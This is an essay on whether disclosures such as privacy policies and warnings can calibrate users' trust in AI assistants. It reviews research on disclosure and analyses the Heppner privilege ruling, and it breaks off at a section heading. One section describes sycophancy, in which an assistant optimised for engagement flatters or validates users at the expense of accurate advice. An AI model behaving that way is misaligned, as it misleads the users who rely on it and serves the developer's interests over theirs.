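# Whether disclosures can calibrate user trust in conversational AI

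## Three false beliefs about AI assistants and what calibrated trust means

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next. People ask assistants about symptoms, legal trouble, family quarrels and shopping decisions, much of which they would once have taken to a doctor, a lawyer or a friend. They often bring the expectations that go with those relationships. Three of these expectations cause trouble: that the conversation is confidential, that the assistant has a professional's expertise and accountability, and that it serves only the user.

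Companies and lawmakers mostly respond with disclosures, which are statements meant to inform users about the assistant, such as a privacy policy or a line of small print under the text box. A disclosure can fail to correct a false belief, or it can overcorrect and scare people away from good help. The aim is calibrated trust, which means that users trust the assistant as much as it deserves in each situation.

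### Confidentiality, expertise and loyalty

In October 2024 a teenager identified in court filings only as R.K.C. asked ChatGPT what his father had meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. His question ended up in the court record, as Waldvogel and De Vynck reported in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (2026). If he had asked a therapist or a lawyer, he could have invoked privilege, a legal rule that keeps certain conversations out of evidence. Chatbot users usually have no privilege to invoke, though the law is unsettled. Cleary Gottlieb's note *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* (2026) describes two federal rulings from February 2026 with opposite outcomes. In United States v. Heppner, a judge refused to protect documents that a defendant had generated with an AI tool, while a judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT queries of a litigant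 who had no lawyer. Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, argue that existing law covers the exchanges a client needs in order to get help from a lawyer.

AI companies can also access users' chats. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company may monitor what users type, train its models on it unless they opt out, and give it to government authorities, for instance to meet a legal obligation. Chats are still rarely exposed in court, though little in the law guarantees that they won't be. The Washington Post's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* (2026) found a dozen cases over two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts.

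One false belief is that an assistant has a professional's expertise and accountability. A parent who asks how much fever medicine to give a two-year-old may trust the assistant's answer as readily as a pharmacist's. But people trust a pharmacist partly because of the training and regulation behind the role. Lee and See (2004) make this point about engineers in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on people who work with autopilots and other automatic systems. A general-purpose assistant has no licence that a board could take away, and OpenAI tells users not to rely on the factual accuracy of its models' output. An assistant's human-like manner can hide this lack of accountability. For *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. They found people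 who mistook human-like empathy for human-like accountability and assumed that health privacy law covered their chats.

AI assistants lack accountability, but they very often have the relevant knowledge. By late 2026, the strongest assistants do better than an unaided layperson on many medical, legal and technical questions. A parent who dismisses a correct answer about a dose, or about a symptom that needs hospital care, also makes a mistake, possibly a worse one than a parent who believes an assistant too easily.

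Loyalty is harder to check than either. A woman who describes a quarrel with her sister and asks whether she was in the right may take the assistant's yes for an independent opinion. It may instead be sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) links the problem to the developer's financial interests: an assistant optimised for engagement may validate a judgment it should question, and a user in a long exchange can't reliably tell whose interest a given reply serves. Advertising adds another interest, since OpenAI personalises the ads it shows to people on its Free and Go plans. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or a guardian, is legally required to act in another person's best interests and, at the least, to disclose conflicts of interest. No such duty currently extends to conversational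 AI, according to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026). The company's interests conflict with the user's only on some questions. Both want the same answer about how to unblock a drain, but they may want different answers about what to buy or whether to keep talking.

Robbins (2025), in *Against an AI Privilege*, says the legal privileges for lawyers, therapists and spouses rest on fiduciary duties, confidentiality safeguards and accountability structures. With each of the three false beliefs, a user assumes that one of these institutions covers the assistant. Users can't see these institutions in any conversation, so they can't easily notice when one is missing.

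### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the agent supplies. Trust and reliance often don't match. A pilot may trust the autopilot but have no time to engage it, and someone who can't reach a doctor may follow a chatbot's advice while doubting it. Lee and See therefore place trust in the middle of a sequence, taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour.

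They also divide the bases of trust into performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers made it). In their table of earlier research, expertise falls under performance, confidentiality under process and loyalty under purpose, so the three beliefs about assistants involve all three bases. People infer one basis from another. After fifty good answers, someone may assume that the assistant is also discreet and well-intentioned, though accuracy is evidence of neither.

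Calibration, in Lee and See's sense, is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Resolution and specificity also matter for chatbots. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. A person with poor resolution trusts an excellent system and a mediocre one about equally. Specificity is whether trust is tied to the particular function and moment, so that a user might rely on an assistant's translations but look up its legal citations. Lee and See's advice to designers, "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", equally rules out aiming for less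 trust.

Questionnaires about trust do not settle whether people's trust is calibrated. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether participants could tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They point out that a participant who accepts every answer from an accurate system will perform well without distinguishing good answers from bad ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes the goal in everyday terms as relying on the AI when it is right and on yourself when it is not.

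### Why lowering trust across the board is not calibration

Suppose an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a user working alone would get half of them right, no matter which half the assistant finds hard. Whenever the user rejects an answer, they use their own judgment instead.

| What the user does | Accepted answers that are right | User's own answers that are right | Right decisions |
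|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 answers | 80 of 100 | none needed | 80 |
| Rejects 20 at random after a general warning | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| Rejects 15 wrong and 5 right answers after a well-aimed warning | 75 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 85 |

Both warnings made the user reject 20 answers. A company that measured only how often people accept the assistant's output would score them as equally effective, yet compared with accepting everything, one left the user with six fewer right decisions and the other with five more. If *w* of the 20 rejected answers are wrong, the user ends with 70 + *w* right decisions, of which 60 + *w* come from the answers they kept and 10 from their own judgment. Random rejection catches only four wrong answers, because only a fifth of all the answers are wrong. The user needs to catch ten to do as well as they would by accepting everything. In general, rejecting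 an answer helps when the assistant is less likely than the user to be right on that question.

A general warning does more harm when the assistant is more accurate. If an assistant gives 95 right answers out of 100 and users reject 20 at random, they make 86 right decisions, a loss of nine, compared with a loss of six for the weaker assistant's users. Overreliance, which means accepting output that is wrong or that the user should have checked, persists even with better assistants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that errors become harder to spot as systems improve, because the wrong answers look as convincing as the right ones.

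Warnings work better if they send people to a dependable source instead of back to their own guesses. Checking 20 random answers against such a source gives 84 right decisions, which is better than accepting everything, and well-aimed checks give 95. Checking takes time, though, and 16 of the 20 random checks would confirm an answer that was already right. The effect of a warning therefore depends a good deal on whether it tells people to doubt or gives them something to check.

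Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) measure this distinction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own judgment. They then compare the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall in two. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions. In the example, the user rejects the same number of answers under either warning, so the gap of 11 decisions reflects discrimination loss. Telling people how often the AI is right may correct a mistaken overall estimate, but it doesn't help them pick out the bad answers. Guo and colleagues also count losses in payoffs rather than errors, which makes sense because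 a wrong answer about a child's medicine can do more harm than one about a film's release date.

Experiments suggest that it is hard to improve people's ability to tell good advice from bad. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that cognitive forcing functions, design features that make people think harder about a recommendation, reduce overreliance but also lead people to reject more good advice. In Raees and Papangelis's tally of intervention studies, appropriate reliance improved in seven, worsened in five and showed no clear effect in six.

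The same reasoning applies to privacy, although there is no set of correct answers to check users' trust against. The Washington Post reports that an employer may be able to read chats on a work account, while OpenAI normally deletes temporary chats within 30 days. A person who hears only that nothing is private may stop asking about an embarrassing rash and gain very little from staying silent. Someone under criminal investigation may be right to stay silent. A user with calibrated trust in confidentiality would distinguish between these situations.

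### What a disclosure has to get through, and where it can appear

A disclosure changes a decision only if the user notices it, understands it, believes it and acts on it. Losses at each step compound. If four in five users who reached each step completed it, only about 41 in 100 would complete all four.

Users may never see a disclosure. OpenAI's warning about factual accuracy is in its privacy policy under the heading "Your rights", after paragraphs on correcting and deleting personal data, where few people worried about a drug dose would look. Users who find a disclosure may not understand what it covers. Someone who reads the passage on sharing data with government authorities must still work out that it applies to their conversation about a divorce. Even users who accept that assistants make mistakes in general may not believe that the fluent, confident answer in front of them could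 be wrong.

The last step often fails. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview and survey study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, found that participants who knew a lot about how companies handle data were not reliably more concerned or more careful. What they could do depended on the tools the company offered. Something similar holds for checking facts. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. When users replied to an answer containing a checkable claim, they visibly asked for support or disputed the claim 28.7% of the time. The assistants invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of those answers and gave an explicit web address in 1.33%. Transcripts do not show private doubts or searches in another window, so the true rate of checking may be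 higher. Still, a user who decides to verify an answer because of a warning often has no link to start from.

A message can reach the user in the company's terms, on the screen, in the assistant's words or through the assistant's conduct. Terms and privacy policies are standing notices, which are the same for every conversation. Footers and banners are also standing notices, but the screen can show a just-in-time notice too, which appears when someone is about to do something risky, such as pasting in a medical record. In the dialogue, the assistant or its operator can remind the user that they are talking to a machine, or say whose instructions the assistant follows. The assistant can also hedge, which means wording a particular answer to signal that it may be wrong.

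Conduct covers what the assistant does, whether or not a notice describes it. This includes refusing some kinds of help, disagreeing when a user is mistaken, and presenting a persona through its name, tone, warmth and claimed role. Users draw conclusions from conduct. A few participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) assumed that their privacy was better protected when the chatbot seemed empathetic, though no privacy policy had implied this. Lee and See had warned in 2004 that a synthetic conversational partner could lead people to attribute human characteristics to a machine and trust it inappropriately. An assistant's tone can therefore contradict, in every conversation, an accurate disclaimer in the company's terms.

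## What earlier research on terms, warnings and conflict-of-interest notices found

Software sellers, websites, hospitals and financial advisers had to make written disclosures long before conversational AI existed. Researchers have measured how many people read these disclosures, how they interpret them and whether they make better decisions afterwards. The results are mostly discouraging, though a few disclosure requirements have worked, partly by changing what the disclosing company did.

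### Terms that people accept without reading

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Students could open its privacy policy or sign up with a single click that counted as agreeing to it, and 74% signed up without opening it. All of the students then had to go through the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read at an ordinary adult speed. They spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and half spent 14 seconds or less.

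Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch planted two clauses in NameDrop's terms. One let the company share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency. The other assigned the user's first-born child to the company, and stayed in force until 2050 for users without children. Of the students, 93% accepted the terms and 98% missed the clauses. Sovern reports in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* that nine expressed concern about giving up a child. Most students saw the policies as an obstacle. Obar (2016), in a submission also called *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, reports that one wanted to sign up "as quick as possible" because friends were already using the site.

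Older people are more likely than younger ones to say that they read privacy policies. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) repeated the test with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to hand over a kidney or another "redundant organ". The participants thought they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had less reason to read than someone spending money.

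People rarely read terms even when they are spending money. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The study tested an argument that economists and judges had used against regulating such contracts, which is that a few careful buyers can protect everyone else because sellers who want their business will offer fair terms to all. One or two buyers in a thousand are probably too few to have that effect.

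Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used the browsing records of 47,399 households at 81 software retailers and found that people read licences only slightly more often when sellers displayed them more prominently. *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, an article on the same question, puts the increase in viewing at about 0.36 percent. The few who did read a licence were as likely to buy when its terms were one-sided as when they were fair.

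Users still have to click a more prominent link to read the policy. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of the people who saw only a link agreed without opening it. Those who were shown the 451-word policy itself looked at it for close to a minute. Putting a short text on the screen therefore gets it some attention, but people may look at it for a minute without understanding it. A policy can count against a user in court even if the user never read it, as happened in United States v. Heppner.

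### A label mistaken for a promise

People who never open a privacy policy may still draw a conclusion from its existence. In three national telephone surveys reported in *Persistent Misperceptions*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) asked American internet users whether a website with a privacy policy needs their permission to share their information with other companies. It does not, since many policies state that the company may share data. Among those who gave a definite answer, 73% got it wrong in 2009, 65% in 2012 and 63% in 2015.

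The decline is less certain than it appears, because these percentages leave out people who were unsure. As a share of everyone interviewed, wrong answers come to about 62%, 53% and 58%, which don't fall steadily. *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*, a later survey report from the Annenberg School for Communication, found that 56% of American adults still didn't understand the term "privacy policy". Turow told the Pew Research Center that many people look only at the label and take it to mean that their privacy is protected.

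People who made this mistake were more likely to agree that existing laws and company practices gave reasonable protection. In 2009, 62% of them agreed, compared with 44% of those who understood the label, and the gap was similar in 2012. A survey can't show which belief came first, and general trust in companies might explain both. Still, a document meant to inform people about data sharing may reassure those who never read it. Turow and colleagues suggest reserving the label for sites that don't share data without permission, and calling other sites' documents something like "what we do with your information".

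Better labels would do little for people who know what happens to their data and have given up on controlling it. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper concluded that a majority of Americans were resigned to losing control of their data. A clear notice may change what people type if they wrongly believe a chat is confidential, but probably not if they already assume that every company collects everything. People who assume this could need a setting that limits the collection.

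Medical research has a far more careful procedure, in which participants receive a consent form and usually talk with a member of the research team before joining a clinical trial. *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades* (Tam and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of what participants had understood. About 76% knew that they could withdraw at any time, but only 52% understood randomisation, the assignment of treatments by chance. About 73% understood the potential risks and side effects by the studies' measures, yet only 55% could name at least one risk. Understanding had not improved over thirty years.

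These figures are much better than those for software licences, as one would expect when a health professional explains the document and the patient's body is at stake. They also show that people can sign a document without fully understanding it. A participant may remember the right to leave a trial, which resembles rights they have elsewhere, but miss that treatments are assigned at random, which conflicts with the usual expectation that a doctor chooses the treatment to suit the patient.

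### Habituation to warnings

*From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016) describes computer security warnings as largely ineffective, even though, unlike licence agreements, they interrupt the user, take seconds to read and concern an immediate risk. It names habituation, the decline in people's response to a message they see repeatedly, as a key reason.

Earlier researchers had mostly inferred habituation from behaviour, which doesn't show whether people have stopped noticing a warning or have noticed it and decided to carry on. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues measured attention more directly. They showed people warnings on five consecutive working days while tracking their eye movements and scanning their brains with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity.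 Attention dropped sharply over the week and recovered only partly between days.

In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) added a three-week field experiment to their scanner research because people in a scanner have no real files to lose. The experiment used the permission warnings that appear when an app asks for access to a device's data or functions. Participants heeded the warnings much less often as the weeks passed. Adherence fell far more slowly, and was still high after three weeks, among those who received polymorphic warnings, which change in appearance each time they are shown. BYU Marriott School of Business' summary of the research, *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), reports that such changes led users to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

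Habituation also spreads from one kind of message to another. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), in *The Fog of Warnings*, studied how people who learn to dismiss everyday notifications then dismiss security warnings too. Users may therefore ignore even a rarely shown warning the first time it appears, because it looks like the dozens of other notifications they close each day.

Usually nothing bad happens after people see a warning, so it is often reasonable for them to learn to ignore it. Users can learn to ignore a line under a chatbot's text box in the same way, since it is identical in every conversation. It also lacks the interruption that gets people to read a security warning the first few times. Changing the line's colour or position might slow the decline in attention, but wouldn't tell users which conversations were risky. If most of the actions a warning interrupts are harmless,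 getting people to obey it more often isn't necessarily an improvement.

### The coin-jar experiment

People may end up worse off even when they read and understand a notice. This matters most for conflicts of interest, where virtually every policy includes disclosure (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, *The Limits of Transparency*). Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested such disclosures with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment in detail.

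The 147 participants were students who acted as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators had an adviser's suggested value and saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away before writing down their own estimate.

Estimators in all three groups were paid for accuracy. They earned $5.00 for an estimate within 50 cents of the true value, 50 cents less for each further 50 cents of error, and nothing if they were off by more than $5.00. In one group, advisers were paid on the same scale, so both sides gained from an accurate estimate. In the other two, advisers gained when the estimator guessed too high. They earned $1.00 if the estimate was 50 cents to a dollar above the true value, and up to $5.50 if it was more than $5.00 above. Estimators in only one of these two groups saw a bold, underlined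 note directly below the suggestion, disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was.

The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
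| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a conflict privately thought the jars were worth about $17, whether or not the estimator knew of the conflict. They suggested about $3 more than they believed when the conflict was hidden and about $7 more when it was disclosed. Estimators became warier after disclosure, and the typical distance between the suggestion and their own estimate grew by about $2.50, which was not enough to offset the $4.00 rise in the suggestions.

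Estimators who were told of the conflict earned about a fifth less than those who weren't, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They also made larger errors, and that difference was clearly significant. Their average estimate, $18.14, was nonetheless almost exactly right, but individual estimates varied widely. People generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes happened to make an estimate more accurate, and discounting that advice could make it less accurate.

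Cain, Loewenstein and Moore removed this complication in a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Participants had detailed information about each house, and the advisers' private estimates came close to the real prices. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,138 on average, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,394, for houses that had sold for about $190,000. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by about $25,600, compared with $11,200 for those who didn't know. They still earned only 87 cents per house, while the others earned $1.37, and here the difference was statistically significant.

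The estimators discounted too little partly because the notice told them that the adviser gained from high estimates, but not how much to subtract. The right amount depends on how honest the adviser is and how much the money tempts them, which a stranger can't judge. Cain adds that people tend to think of bias as deliberate lying, so they make little allowance for an adviser who has sincerely come to believe a convenient answer. Many patients accept that conflicts of interest affect doctors in general, but can't imagine their own doctor being affected.

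Numbers are also hard to ignore once people have seen them, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people live in the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the figure came from someone trying to get an artificially high answer from them. The answers still followed the figures, and the warnings made no significant difference.

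The advisers had two reasons to exaggerate more. Someone who expects the listener to discount a suggestion can raise it in advance to compensate, which the researchers call strategic exaggeration. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience, since the listener has been warned and exaggerating begins to seem fair. They call this moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that tested both reactions. Neither reaction has to occur in a chatbot whose operator adds a fixed notice after the system has written its answer. But the chatbot's users would still face the estimators' difficulty, because a label disclosing that a company earns money from a recommendation, such as an advertising label, doesn't show how much worse the recommendation is.

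### Pressure to comply, and later results

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it. If a financial adviser mentions earning a commission on a fund, a client who turns the fund down knows the adviser will lose that money. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from somebody else, when people could decide in private, or when they could change their minds later. Chatbot users usually decide in private, so the effect may be weaker for them, though a companion chatbot that seems hurt by a refusal could restore some of it.

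Other researchers have not always found that disclosure backfires. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013), deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. Advisers considered deception no less immoral when the other person knew of the conflict, which is evidence against moral licensing as a general rule. Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect in a later coin-jar experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make conflicts of interest worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients.

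Cain and Banker review this disagreement in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020). Feedback, sanctions and professional norms appear to reduce disclosure's perverse effects in some experiments. But Cain and Banker doubt many of the favourable results, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the original experiment and so has a stake in the argument, but the objection is fair, since a patient whose doctor mentions a consulting contract has no such clear sign of deliberate deception.

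The experiments suggest that advisers sometimes exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest, depending on their incentives and on who is watching. Advice-takers' failure to discount the advice by the right amount is easier to explain but harder to fix, because a disclosure that only states the conflict omits the size of the bias.

### The argument over mandated disclosure

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2011) argue that lawmakers should largely stop relying on mandated disclosure. They think it requires too much of everyone involved, because it works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them properly, and people read them, understand them and use them well. Clearer writing solves only part of the problem, because even if every document were short, a person who rents a flat, takes out a loan, visits a hospital and installs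 a few apps would meet more disclosures than anyone could study.

They also explain why legislatures keep passing disclosure laws. These laws cost the government little, appeal both to people who favour free markets and to those who want consumer protection, and look like action after a scandal. A disclosure law can then take the place of a rule that addresses the harm itself. The people best able to use complicated information are usually educated and well off, so poorer and less educated people may pay for disclosures that don't help them. On this view, most people would rather get sound advice from an expert in mortgages or surgery than become one.

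Defenders of disclosure can accept most of this and still object to how critics measure success. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) review the research in *Disclosure: Psychology Changes Everything* and conclude that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a considerable effect on the organisations that provide it. A company that has to publish an embarrassing number may work to improve it first, because it fears journalists, competitors or investors, or overestimates how closely customers are reading. A study that measures only the effect on readers would miss this.

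Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example of disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post their health inspection grade, an A, B or C, in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. Customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the improvement, so Jin and Leslie inferred that restaurants had become cleaner.

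*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) overturned the health result, using more complete hospital data and records of reported illnesses. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before grading began, which made the following years look healthier by comparison. Neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. A grade that is easy to read is also only as informative as the inspection behind it. For *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho examined more than 700,000 inspections and found that nearly all restaurants in San Diego received an A, while a good score in New York was a poor predictor of how clean a restaurant would be at its next inspection.

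The evidence for food labels is stronger. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined 60 studies of labels on packages, menus and shop displays. Labelling lowered consumers' energy intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%. Manufacturers also reduced the salt in their products by 8.9% and the trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, by 64.3%. Bans and publicity about trans fats contributed to that drop, so labels don't explain all of it. Shoppers who never read a label would also have benefited from the change in recipes.

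This partly answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider. Manufacturers could replace trans fats at a tolerable cost, and anyone could test a biscuit for them. But a general statement that a company may use customers' data to improve its services contains no embarrassing figure, so the company may never have to change anything.

### Conditions under which disclosure has worked

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compared eighteen transparency policies, including nutrition labels, school report cards and rankings of how easily cars roll over. The effective ones supplied information that people could use in decisions they were already making. A car buyer, for example, can consider a safety rating alongside price and fuel consumption. Manufacturers can then see that buyers prefer safer cars and redesign the less safe ones. By contrast, people usually see a privacy policy after they have decided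 to join a service, and they can't negotiate terms they dislike.

Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman recommend disclosures that are simple, vivid and standardised, so that people can compare one company with another. Simple disclosures are less useful when the risk varies. One grade can describe a restaurant's kitchen fairly well, but users couldn't tell from a single accuracy score which of an assistant's answers to doubt.

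Conflict-of-interest notices do more good when advisers can avoid the conflict. In three experiments for *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an arrangement that would reward biased advice. Advisers who expected to disclose their choice were more likely to turn the arrangement down so that they could report having no conflict. The coin-jar advisers could not refuse the conflict, because the experimenters had set their pay.

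Where a conflict remains, recipients need some way to judge the size of the bias. Cain expects disclosure to help patients and home buyers much less than institutional investors and experienced lawyers, who have seen enough conflicted advice to know how much to discount it. Cain and colleagues found that putting unbiased advice next to the biased advice helps people without that experience. An estimator who sees a biased suggestion of $24 next to an unbiased one of $17 doesn't have to guess how much the first is inflated.

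In consent research, conversation has tended to improve understanding more than new materials have. *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research* (Flory and Emanuel, 2004) reviewed trials of different ways to explain a study to the people joining it. Videos and other multimedia improved understanding significantly in only three of twelve trials. Longer discussions did so in three of five, and the other two came close to significance. In a discussion, participants can ask what randomisation means for their own treatment, and the researcher can learn from their questions what the form failed to explain.

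## A privacy policy as notice: United States v. Heppner

In February 2026, a federal judge in New York held in United States v. Heppner that Anthropic's privacy policy had put Claude's users on notice that their chats were not confidential. The judge gave legal force to a standing notice without asking whether the user had read it. People also accept the policy without discussing it with anyone, whereas a patient given a consent form can usually ask what it means.

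Bradley Heppner was an executive of several companies, including the publicly traded GWG Holdings, and prosecutors accused him of defrauding GWG's investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy and the arguments he might make. His lawyers hadn't asked him to do this, but he typed in some of what they had told him and later shared the reports with them.

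A grand jury indicted Heppner on 28 October 2025. In early November, in connection with his arrest, FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. His lawyers claimed the documents were privileged, and prosecutors agreed not to inspect them until the court had decided. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government at a hearing on 10 February 2026 and filed his written opinion on 17 February.

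### The grounds of the ruling

Attorney-client privilege protects communications that are between a client and a lawyer, confidential, and made to obtain or give legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) found that the documents lacked at least two of these three elements, and perhaps all of them.

Rakoff thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the privilege claim. Some commentators had compared typing into Claude to using an online word processor. He replied that using a word processor doesn't create a privilege either, and that every recognised privilege requires "a trusting human relationship", a phrase he took from Robbins's essay against an AI privilege.

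On confidentiality, Rakoff relied on the version of Anthropic's privacy policy dated 19 February 2025. He said that under the policy, Anthropic collects what users type and what Claude answers, uses this data to train Claude, and may disclose it to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities". He concluded that the policy "clearly puts Claude's users on notice" that Anthropic may disclose personal data in connection with disputes or litigation, even without a subpoena, and that Heppner therefore could have had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality. Heppner also gave up any privilege that information from his lawyers might have had by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by telling any other third party.

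Rakoff wrote that Claude's users consent to the privacy policy. He did not discuss whether Heppner had opened it, because his test was what a user could reasonably expect, and the law often treats people as knowing the contents of a document they have accepted. The policy's clauses on disclosure counted against Heppner even though agents found the documents in his home and did not get them from Anthropic.

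Rakoff also cited a January 2026 decision in the copyright litigation against OpenAI for the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily share with a platform. According to The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), that decision upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed. Disclosing an anonymised log exposes a user less than disclosing a named defendant's notes on his own defence, so the decision only modestly supports Rakoff's conclusion.

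Rakoff thought the purpose of the chats was perhaps a closer question. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. Because they had not told him to use it, Rakoff asked whether Heppner had meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, and pointed out that Claude disclaims giving any. He cited a test in which prosecutors had asked Claude whether it could give legal advice. Claude answered, "I'm not a lawyer and can't provide formal legal advice or recommendations", and suggested consulting a qualified attorney.

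The opinion contains no finding that Claude ever told Heppner "I'm not a lawyer." Its answer to prosecutors is weak evidence of what Heppner intended, especially as Claude had helped him with reports on defence strategy, which many people would regard as legal help. The disclaimer also concerns Claude's qualifications, so a user would need to know how privilege works to infer from it that prosecutors might read the conversation.

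Heppner's lawyers also invoked the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff read the doctrine as a protection for lawyers' thinking, and disagreed with a magistrate judge in his district who had applied it more broadly. Heppner had created the documents on his own initiative, and his lawyers conceded that the documents affected their later strategy but did not reflect their strategy at the time.

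The work product holding did not rely on the privacy policy, and the absence of a lawyer was enough to defeat attorney-client privilege, so Heppner would have lost even if Anthropic had promised him complete secrecy. The notice holding could matter more in a future case. Rakoff suggested that if lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent, as an outside expert can. A court that accepted this would still have to decide whether the chats were confidential, and the provider's policy could determine the outcome.

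### Email, cloud storage and the argument over confidentiality

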